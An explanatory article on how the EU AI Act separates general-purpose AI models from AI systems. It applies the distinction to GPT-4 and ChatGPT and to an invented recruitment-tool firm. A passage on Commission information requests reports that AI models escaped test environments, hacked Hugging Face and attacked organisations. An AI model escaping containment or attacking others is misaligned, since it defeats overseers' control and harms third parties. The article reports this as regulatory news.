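# General-purpose AI models and AI systems under the EU AI Act: why they are not the same thing

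## What the AI Act means by a model and by a system

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages that run to August 2028. Most of these rules concern AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications. A separate chapter, which legislators added during negotiations, concerns general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the large trained networks on which companies build many such products. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a GPAI model, while ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI has run on GPT-4 and other models, is an AI system.

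Many writers on the Act overlook this difference. Some call ChatGPT a general-purpose AI model. Others treat the rules for models and systems as one set, so they apply a duty meant for whoever trains a model to the chatbot, or the other way round. The two mistakes often occur together, but a writer can correctly call ChatGPT a system and still apply the model rules to it.

### The definitions

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that runs with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, lists the seven elements that the European Commission identifies in this definition: machine-based operation, varying levels of autonomy, adaptiveness,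 explicit or implicit objectives, inference, outputs and interaction. Adaptiveness is optional because, under Article 3(1), a system "may" adapt after deployment. ChatGPT clearly meets the definition because it infers a reply from the prompt, rather than returning one that a person wrote, and the reply can change what the reader does next.

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider places the model on the market, but it excludes unreleased models in research, development or prototyping. The article mentions training on a large amount of data with self-supervision (the network learns by predicting parts of its own training data, without human labels) as a typical case,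 but doesn't require it.

As a rule of thumb for "significant generality", the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit in which the Act counts computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can still qualify below this threshold or fail to qualify above it. *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, repeats the Commission's examples of models too narrow to count however much computation went into them: models that only transcribe speech, raise the resolution of images or generate music.

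The term most likely to cause confusion is "general-purpose AI system" (GPAI system), which Article 3(66) defines as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. ChatGPT is an example. A railway's help bot that runs on the same model but answers only questions about timetables would be an AI system but, on this wording, not a GPAI system. GPAI systems are a type of AI system, not a third category beside models and systems. *AI Literacy*, the European Commission's questions and answers on staff training, lists GPAI models separately from AI systems, "including GPAI systems".

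The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. Article 3(63) uses the term but defines only what makes such a model general-purpose. This is common in the field. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms from laws, standards and academic papers, but only 43 of models. The gap in the Act matters less than one might expect because general-purpose models are the only models with their own rules, as RTR, the Austrian regulator, notes in its guidance.

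*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) sorts the whole field by asking whether a thing is a model or a system, and whether its purpose is specific or general. With examples filled in, the grid looks like this:

| | Model | System |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | A network that only transcribes speech | A tool that only screens CVs |
| General purpose | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |

The Act has no chapter specifically for the speech network, but if someone builds the network into a product, the rules for systems may apply to that product.

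### Recital 97 and the missing component

The EU AI Act explains the difference between a model and a system in its preamble. *Recital 97*, one of the numbered explanations that guide interpretation without imposing duties, says that the notion of a GPAI model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems to enable legal certainty". It describes models as "essential components of AI systems" but not as systems on their own. A model needs further components to become a system, and the recital's only example is a user interface.

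The same recital lists the ways a company may put a model on the market by itself: through a software library, through an application programming interface (API, a connection over which other software sends requests to the model), as a download, or as a physical copy. A company can therefore market a model without a chatbot. A developer who downloads a file of model weights has a component, and must add software around it before anyone can use it for conversation.

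Recital 97 also shows that the Act's obligations for models are separate from its obligations for AI systems. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and supplies that system, the model obligations continue to apply "in addition to those for AI systems".

The distinction between a model and a system depends heavily on this recital, which has no binding force of its own. Without it, Article 3(1) would arguably cover a model running on a server, since such a model also infers from an input how to generate an output. The phrase "such as for example a user interface" also leaves open which other components would turn a model into a system, and how minimal they could be. ChatGPT is still clearly a system, because it combines a model with a website, apps, user accounts and much other software.

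### The Commission's answers

The European Commission, which supervises GPAI models through its AI Office, has explained the difference between a model and a system several times. In its questions and answers from late 2024, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, it repeated that providers who build a model into their own system normally also place the model on the market when they supply the system.

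The March 2025 version of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives the principle behind the Act's separate rules for models and systems. The provisions on AI systems, in Chapters II to IV, "depend on the context of use of the system", while the provisions on GPAI models, in Chapter V, apply to the model itself, however it is later used.

Suppose two companies build on the same model. One sells an app that drafts birthday greetings, and the other sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is among the uses that can make a system high-risk, which places heavy duties on the system's provider. Drafting greetings is not one of those uses. The provider of the underlying model must produce the same documentation in both cases. It has additional duties if the model is among the most capable, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training computation,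 but this classification doesn't depend on what the two companies build.

In the same questions and answers, the European Commission treats the division of labour as partly unsettled. It calls it "an important question" which safety measures belong at the model layer and which at the system layer. The question arose over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply. The code covers only the rules for models.

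By 2026 enough people were asking about the distinction that the Commission listed it among the standard questions on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* answers with the text of Article 3(1), a reference to Article 3(63), and quotations from Recital 97 and Recital 99, the latter of which gives large generative models as the typical example of a GPAI model. It ends by referring readers to the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, but the Commission offers nothing beyond the recitals to explain the word "model".

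In practice, the two regimes also differ in whom they bind. The provisions on systems cover providers, deployers (organisations that use a system in their work), importers and distributors. The provisions on GPAI models regulate only the provider, as the European Commission points out on its Service Desk. An employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market is not that model's provider and need not check whether the model complies. A company that integrates the model into its own AI system may have duties under the rules for systems.

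The most recent official statement on the distinction between models and systems is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Among other things, Article 50 requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI. Paragraphs 26 and 27 of the guidelines include chatbots among the GPAI systems that Article 50 covers, and add that the article "does not explicitly apply to GPAI models". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

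### Who put GPT-4 and ChatGPT side by side?

The European Commission has discussed GPT-4 and ChatGPT in separate documents. EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a copy of the questions and answers that the Commission issued after the political deal of December 2023, names GPT-4 as one of the most advanced GPAI models, above the 10^25 threshold. In its questions and answers on AI literacy, the Commission told companies that the literacy duty in Article 4 applies if their employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. That duty concerns people who operate and use AI systems, so the answer makes sense only if ChatGPT is an AI system.

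RTR names ChatGPT as an example of a GPAI system, as does a legal explainer on JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*. One public European Parliament page mentions both ChatGPT and GPT-4 and calls GPT-4 an "AI model", though that page has problems of its own. The pairing of GPT-4 as the model and ChatGPT as the system is best taken as a convenient illustration that agrees with the official texts, not as a quotation from the Commission.

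### How the drafting fed the confusion

The confusion between models and systems comes partly from the legislative history. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems and focused on their intended purpose. General-purpose AI did not appear in it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the term "general purpose AI system" in its negotiating text of December 2022. Parliament's position of June 2023 instead used "foundation model". Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues traced these terms through the three texts and thought it necessary to explain separately that "AI system" and "AI model" are distinct concepts.

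ChatGPT was released while the Act was being negotiated. According to Lenhart and colleagues, its success in late 2022 left policymakers trying to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a framework for narrow uses. Negotiators argued over the solution until the last minute and settled on tiers of duties for "general-purpose AI models". The older term, "foundation models", remained in use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) uses it in the title but uses "general-purpose AI models" in the text. In July 2025, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) still used "foundation models", which the final Act does not mention.

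The term "foundation model" is only out of date, but "general-purpose AI system" is more confusing because the final Act still uses it, in a different role. In the Council's text, the new duties were to apply to general-purpose AI systems. In the adopted law, they apply to GPAI models, and a GPAI system is a type of AI system covered by the ordinary system rules. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) therefore attached a term from the Act to the wrong duties when it told clients of new obligations on "providers of general purpose AI systems, including generative AI systems like ChatGPT".

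### The mistake in print

In July 2025 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, carried a news report on the new Code of Practice. According to the report, the code applies to "major GPAI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT", along with Gemini, Llama and Grok. Llama is a family of models. Gemini and Grok are names that their makers use for both models and the chatbots built on them, so listing them as models is defensible. ChatGPT, however, is a product, and the code's commitments apply to OpenAI as provider of the underlying models, not to the product itself. The report's next paragraph says GPAI models are "defined as systems", but Article 3(63) defines them as models, and Recital 97 distinguishes models from systems.

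*General-purpose AI*, a fact sheet from New Zealand's innovation agency, Callaghan Innovation, starts by drawing the distinction correctly. It describes GPAI models as the language models "used by" applications such as ChatGPT, and explains that GPAI systems combine a model with other components and a user interface. But its examples of GPAI model providers are "OpenAI in the case of ChatGPT and Microsoft in the case of Copilot", which are both products. OpenAI does provide models, so the fact sheet's only mistake there is naming ChatGPT instead of a model. Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft first built on OpenAI's models, so calling Microsoft the model provider because of Copilot confuses the company that builds the product with the company that supplies the model. The fact sheet also calls organisations that use GPAI models "Deployers", but under the Act a deployer is someone who uses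 an AI *system*, and the rules for models have no such role.

The European Parliament's explainer *EU AI Act* merges the rules for models with the rules for systems. It states that "Generative AI, like ChatGPT" must disclose that content is AI-generated, be designed to prevent illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. Disclosure is a system rule under Article 50, while the training summary is a model rule under Article 53. The design requirement is in neither article, and the list as a whole looks like a leftover from Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. Linklaters' *EU's AI Act moves to the final stage of adoption*, published the day Parliament adopted that position, referred to rules for "artificial intelligence systems, such as ChatGPT", which was a fair enough description at the time.

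The timeline on Parliament's page contains a related error. It lists transparency rules for "general-purpose AI systems" as applying twelve months after entry into force. That is correct for GPAI models, whose rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Article 50's transparency rules for systems began to apply a year later, on 2 August 2026.

Journalists also use the two terms interchangeably, though with less at stake. AFP's *EU Parliament adopts 'pioneering' rules on AI* counts ChatGPT among "powerful systems" in its first sentence and among "the most powerful models" in its second.

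Using the two terms interchangeably is harmless in ordinary speech. People who call ChatGPT an AI model mean that it is an AI, and few of them could say which model answered their last question. The distinction matters when someone has to work out who has which legal obligations. The Callaghan Innovation fact sheet correctly states that users of GPAI models have no specific obligations "in relation to those models". A small firm could read this and conclude that it has no obligations at all for its own chatbot built on such a model, which may well be false.

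A regulator's intervention can also change a system without changing the model behind it. Sun and colleagues cite the Italian data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model it then ran on. The authority acted under EU data protection law, before the AI Act existed. It let ChatGPT return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, though the personal data may have remained in the model.

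## GPT-4 and ChatGPT: one company with both a model and a system

Under the AI Act, OpenAI is a provider of GPAI models because it markets models in the EU, and a provider of AI systems because it runs a chatbot there under its own name. It therefore has both sets of duties. Article 2(1)(a), which determines whom the Act covers, lists the two kinds of provider separately. The changes of July 2026 kept this separate listing, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

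OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and newer models run ChatGPT today. By July 2026 the company's flagship model was Sol, according to The Next Web. The analysis below applies to all of these models, but the deadlines differ depending on when OpenAI first put each model on the EU market.

### Duties for the model

Article 53 requires the provider of a GPAI model to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

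The technical documentation is for regulators. According to the European Commission's questions and answers for model providers, it covers the model's architecture, the training process, the data for training, testing and validation, the computing resources and the energy consumption. OpenAI doesn't have to publish this information but must give it to the AI Office on request. A national authority that needs the information has to request it through the AI Office.

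OpenAI must make a separate document available to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, without waiting for a request. The document covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights reservations, the notices copyright holders use to opt out of data mining of their works. OpenAI has to publish only one of the four items, the training summary. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it markets a model there.

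Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a class in which the Commission already placed GPT-4 in December 2023. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and misuse. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

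These duties can begin before a model is finished. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waits for the answer before starting its risk assessment risks breaching them.

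OpenAI has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as have Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that doesn't follow the code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Releasing the chatbot also releases the model

These duties apply even if OpenAI does not sell GPT-4 by itself, because supplying a system that contains the model normally places the model on the market too.

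If OpenAI had never opened an API and had offered GPT-4 only inside ChatGPT, it would still have placed GPT-4 on the market on the day EU users could first reach it through the chatbot. With no downstream providers, the duty to inform them would have had little effect. But the AI Office could still have demanded the technical documentation, and OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of the training content. If access through a chatbot did not count as placing the model on the market, a company could avoid the whole chapter on models by offering its strongest model only through its own product.

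### What OpenAI must tell ChatGPT's users

The main rule for ChatGPT as a system is Article 50. Its first paragraph requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, no later than the start of the first interaction. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission lists four conditions for this duty: the product must be an AI system, it must hold a genuine two-way exchange, the exchange must be direct, and the other party must be a human being. ChatGPT meets all four. A spam filter does not hold a two-way exchange, and a tool that suggests replies to a human customer-service worker does not interact directly with the customer.

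The provider need not tell people they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. OpenAI can probably rely on this exception when someone opens the ChatGPT app, since few people do that expecting a human, though the European Commission wants regulators to read the exception narrowly. The exception is less likely to apply when ChatGPT writes to someone else on a user's behalf, for instance to book a table. In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the Commission expects such an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Where a system may interact with children, as ChatGPT may, children must also be able to understand the notice.

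Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its artificial origin. The mark can be invisible to the reader. OpenAI must therefore mark an essay or a picture that ChatGPT generates, unless ChatGPT only helped with standard editing of the user's own material. The Commission excludes source code and short strings of characters, so OpenAI need not mark a script that ChatGPT writes for a programmer.

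The Commission published a second code of practice on 10 June 2026, which covers this marking and the labelling of what AI systems produce. It is easy to confuse with the code that OpenAI signed for its models, which covers documentation, training data and systemic risk.

Article 50 also applies to deployers. A newspaper that uses ChatGPT to write about politics, and publishes the text without human review or editorial control, must label it as AI-generated. OpenAI's invisible mark doesn't fulfil the newspaper's duty.

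### Marking content inside the model

Article 50 does not explicitly apply to GPAI models, but according to paragraph 27 of the guidelines, a company that provides both the model and the system can put the transparency measures in the model. For example, OpenAI could build an image model that puts a hidden watermark in every picture, including those made in ChatGPT. The legal duty would still apply to the system, so if the watermark failed, OpenAI would be in breach as the system's provider even though the fault lay in the model.

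The Commission only encourages other model providers to take such measures, mainly because the measures would help downstream providers meet their own duties. Paragraph 24 takes the same approach to free and open-source components. Someone who publishes an open-source model that is not itself an AI system has no duties under Article 50, but an open-source chatbot is not exempt.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission accepts in paragraph 27 that marking may also, "where appropriate", form part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires. One watermark could then help OpenAI comply with the rules for both models and systems.

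### Prohibited practices

Article 5, which bans some uses of AI outright, is also a rule about systems. Most of the bans, such as the one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, have applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

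The new bans can apply to a general chatbot regardless of what its provider intended. Under the wording reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not market a system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless it has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent them. Training and architecture are largely properties of the model, so an authority that examines ChatGPT under Article 5 may have to study the model too, even though the ban is on the system. Marking output correctly is no defence, since the Commission points out that complying with Article 50 doesn't make a system or its output lawful.

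### Dates, supervisors and fines

OpenAI's main duties under the AI Act, leaving aside the high-risk rules that would apply if it marketed ChatGPT for a use such as recruitment, are as follows:

| Rule | Duty | Applies from | Supervisor | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Article 53 | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, training summary | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models marketed before 2 August 2025) | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
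| Model with systemic risk: Article 55 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Same dates as Article 53 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| System: Article 50(1) | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| System: Article 50(2) | Mark generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems marketed before 2 August 2026) | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
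| System: Article 5 | Keep out of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the two newest bans) | AI Office | €35 million or 7% |

The limit in every row is the higher of the two amounts. In both pairs, the percentage is higher than the fixed sum when turnover exceeds €500 million, so the percentage sets the limit for a company as large as OpenAI.

For the first year of the model rules, the Commission could not fine a provider that broke them. The AI Office spent that year supporting providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its formal powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a company that has not broken Article 53 or 55, because refusing a request for information or blocking a model evaluation is itself an offence, as the lawyer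 Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

GPT-4 was on the market before 2 August 2025, so OpenAI has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. A model that OpenAI first marketed after August 2025 had to comply from its first day, so it matters whether an update counts as a new model.

ChatGPT had a much shorter transition. In section 8.4 of the guidelines, the Commission explains that a system that both converses and generates content could use the extra time for the marking duty in Article 50(2) but not for the disclosure duty in Article 50(1). OpenAI therefore had to meet the disclosure duty by 2 August 2026 and the marking duty by 2 December 2026. It does not have to mark content that ChatGPT produced before August.

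Although the model rules took effect first, ChatGPT already has to comply in full, while OpenAI has until the following summer to complete the paperwork for GPT-4.

National authorities enforce Article 50 against most chatbots, but the AI Office supervises ChatGPT because the company that provides it also made the model. The original Article 75 already gave the AI Office powers over such systems, and the amended version makes the office "exclusively competent" for them. The European Parliament notes in its summary that this includes cases where two companies in the same group make the model and the system. The amendment excludes some systems, including those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, but a general chatbot is none of these.

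The Bundesnetzagentur therefore cannot open its own case against OpenAI if it suspects that ChatGPT breaks the Act. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office must reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The newspaper's national authority still handles the case of the unlabelled article, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

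The AI Office supervises both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but under different parts of the Act. Over ChatGPT it has the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. It can enter business premises in the EU, examine records and order access to the system. It can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to cooperate or to correct a breach. To know which powers to use, the office has to decide whether a suspected fault concerns the model, the system or both.

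### ChatGPT as a search engine

Another set of duties comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

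A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct users to a website if they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks from illegal content that the service spreads, and the service's negative effects on minors, users' well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

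Both laws use the term "systemic risks", but the AI Act applies it to what a very capable model could do, whatever product contains it, while the DSA applies it to the effects of one service on its users and on society. If OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT, the service would keep its DSA designation, and another company's chatbot on the old model wouldn't inherit it. There will still be overlap. Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface told AFP that OpenAI already has risk-management duties under the AI Act and that the DSA "could widen the scope". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

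The designation also affects supervision under the AI Act, because the amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over any AI system that is, or is part of, a designated search engine or platform. The AI Office now has two separate grounds for supervising ChatGPT, one based on the designation and the other on OpenAI having made the model. The exclusions for areas such as critical infrastructure apply only to the second.

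### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

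On the available evidence, these questions concern models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that they address "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Security and evaluation are central to Article 55 and are unrelated to whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI or marks its images. Both incidents took place in the companies' own tests, not in a customer's conversation with ChatGPT or Claude. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, referred to "KI-Systeme" (AI systems) getting out of control and described OpenAI as the developer of ChatGPT. That is ordinary usage, but a reader could easily conclude that the Commission was investigating the chatbot.

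As of early December, the Commission had not opened a formal case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research.

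## A company that builds a product on another company's model

Many companies sell AI products without having trained a model. Kestrel, an invented firm with 30 employees in Ghent, sells a tool for screening job applicants and pays a large AI company for API access to the GPAI model that the tool uses. An employer uploads a job description and a batch of CVs. Kestrel's software sends them to the model with Kestrel's instructions and returns a ranked list with a score and a short explanation for each applicant.

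Kestrel could wrongly assume that the AI Act's duties for GPAI models apply to it because it uses one, or that its product complies with the Act because the model does.

### "We use GPT, so the GPAI obligations are ours"

The chapter on GPAI models binds only a model's provider, and Kestrel did not develop the model, commission it or market it under its own name. Under paragraph 57 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company that first supplies a model to another firm on the EU market is the model's provider, while the firm that builds the model into a system and sells the result may be the system's provider. Kestrel therefore doesn't have to document how the AI company trained the model or publish a summary of the training content, and it lacks the information to do either.

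There is an exception if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded its model from the EU market, which Kestrel should check before it signs a contract. If Kestrel obtained such a model outside the EU and sold a tool built on it in Belgium, the European Commission would treat Kestrel as the provider of the model. Without such an exclusion, the developer would be the provider as soon as Kestrel's tool reached the EU market, even if the developer had never sold anything there.

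### "The model complies, so our product does"

Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III that normally make a system high-risk, whatever model it runs on. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Even if the model's documentation is complete and its provider fully compliant, Kestrel will not know whether its own instructions lead the model to mark down applicants who took parental leave unless it tests for this itself.

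A recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the same draft as treating human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, though necessary for compliance. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems whose risk of harm is not significant, for instance those with no material effect on how a decision turns out, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. But even if Kestrel's tool only advises, a recruiter who reads its ranked list from the top is presumably influenced by it.

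Kestrel's system also profiles people, and the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that a system that does this is always high-risk and cannot use the exceptions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. Scoring job applicants is a clear example. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout would be much more likely to be exempt, but its provider would have to document its assessment that the exemption applies before selling the tool.

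### What Kestrel must do for its tool

As the provider of a high-risk system, Kestrel must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify how the tool could harm applicants, test for those harms and reduce them. The tool must record events automatically so that Kestrel or an authority can later trace what happened. Kestrel must also design it so that a recruiter can supervise it properly, which would be difficult if the recruiter saw only a score. Kestrel must also meet requirements for technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

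Data governance is difficult for a firm that uses someone else's model. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data, and Kestrel has never seen the data used to train the model. But it can choose good test data, such as applications from people of different ages and backgrounds for the same job. To check for discrimination, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally prohibits it from processing. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, allows this processing where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. Kestrel must keep the data secure, not share it with anyone, and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

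Before selling the tool, Kestrel must check it against all these requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For a recruitment system, the provider can do this itself without an outside body. Kestrel then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It also needs a quality management system and, as the European Commission notes on its Service Desk, must keep its documentation for ten years. The Act lets small firms use a simplified form for the technical documentation and a simpler quality management system.

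### When these duties start

None of the high-risk duties apply to Kestrel yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved it to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk under Annex I, such as AI safety components in lifts or toys, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. A firm that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

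If Kestrel starts selling its tool before the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, Article 111(2) subjects the tool to those rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this to later copies of the same "type and model" of system, where "model" means a product line, not a GPAI model. AI companies regularly withdraw old models from their APIs, so Kestrel will eventually have to switch to a new one. The recital doesn't address whether that counts as a significant design change. If the new model ranked applicants differently, Kestrel would find it hard to argue that the change was minor. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

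Some rules already apply to Kestrel, including the bans in Article 5 and, if the tool chats with applicants, the duty to tell them they are dealing with an AI. Another rule requires both providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff (Data Protection Report, 2026).

A national authority supervises Kestrel's tool, because Kestrel and the AI company are separate businesses. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for a small firm the lower of the two figures applies. Kestrel's turnover is €4 million, so its fine could be at most €120,000.

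### What the model's provider must give Kestrel

Kestrel can't meet its duties without information that only the model's provider has. The provider must therefore give downstream firms the documentation they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own obligations, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers.

Kestrel can use each part of the documentation. The acceptable-use policy shows whether the provider permits use of the model for recruitment. The model's limitations, such as poor performance in some languages, belong in Kestrel's risk assessment. Information about where the training data came from and how the provider selected it helps with data governance. The technical specifications show which inputs the model accepts and what infrastructure it needs.

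The model's provider writes this documentation for every firm that might use the model, so it may not cover details such as how the model handles CVs in Dutch. Article 25(4) therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies that such an agreement must cover, and made a breach of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine. This helps Kestrel, since a firm of 30 people has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

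Documentation for an older model such as GPT-4 isn't due until 2 August 2027, which would leave Kestrel only four months to use it before its own deadline.

Kestrel could instead download an open-source model and run it on its own servers. The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk can be exempt from supplying documentation to downstream firms. Article 25(4) also exempts open-source components, but expressly excludes GPAI models from that exemption. Read literally, the article would require Kestrel to have a written agreement with a developer that may not know Kestrel exists.

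### What Kestrel's customers must do

An employer that screens applicants with Kestrel's tool is a deployer. It has no duties for the underlying model, but from 2 December 2027 it will have several for the system. Under Article 26, it must follow Kestrel's instructions for use, monitor how the tool works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

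Both companies have duties relating to human oversight. Kestrel must make oversight possible and describe it in the instructions, and the employer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who has to process 400 applications in an afternoon and isn't allowed to depart from the ranking would be unlikely to qualify.

A public employer, such as a city council, must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but a supermarket chain hiring cashiers does not have to. Under the amended Article 27, the council may reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment.

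An employer also becomes a provider under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name on Kestrel's tool, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that set up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore take on all the duties described above for Kestrel. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

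### If Kestrel fine-tunes the model

Suppose Kestrel fine-tunes the model to improve its rankings, which means training it further on Kestrel's own examples, in this case old applications with recruiters' assessments. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the firm that did the tuning becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission considers the firm a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

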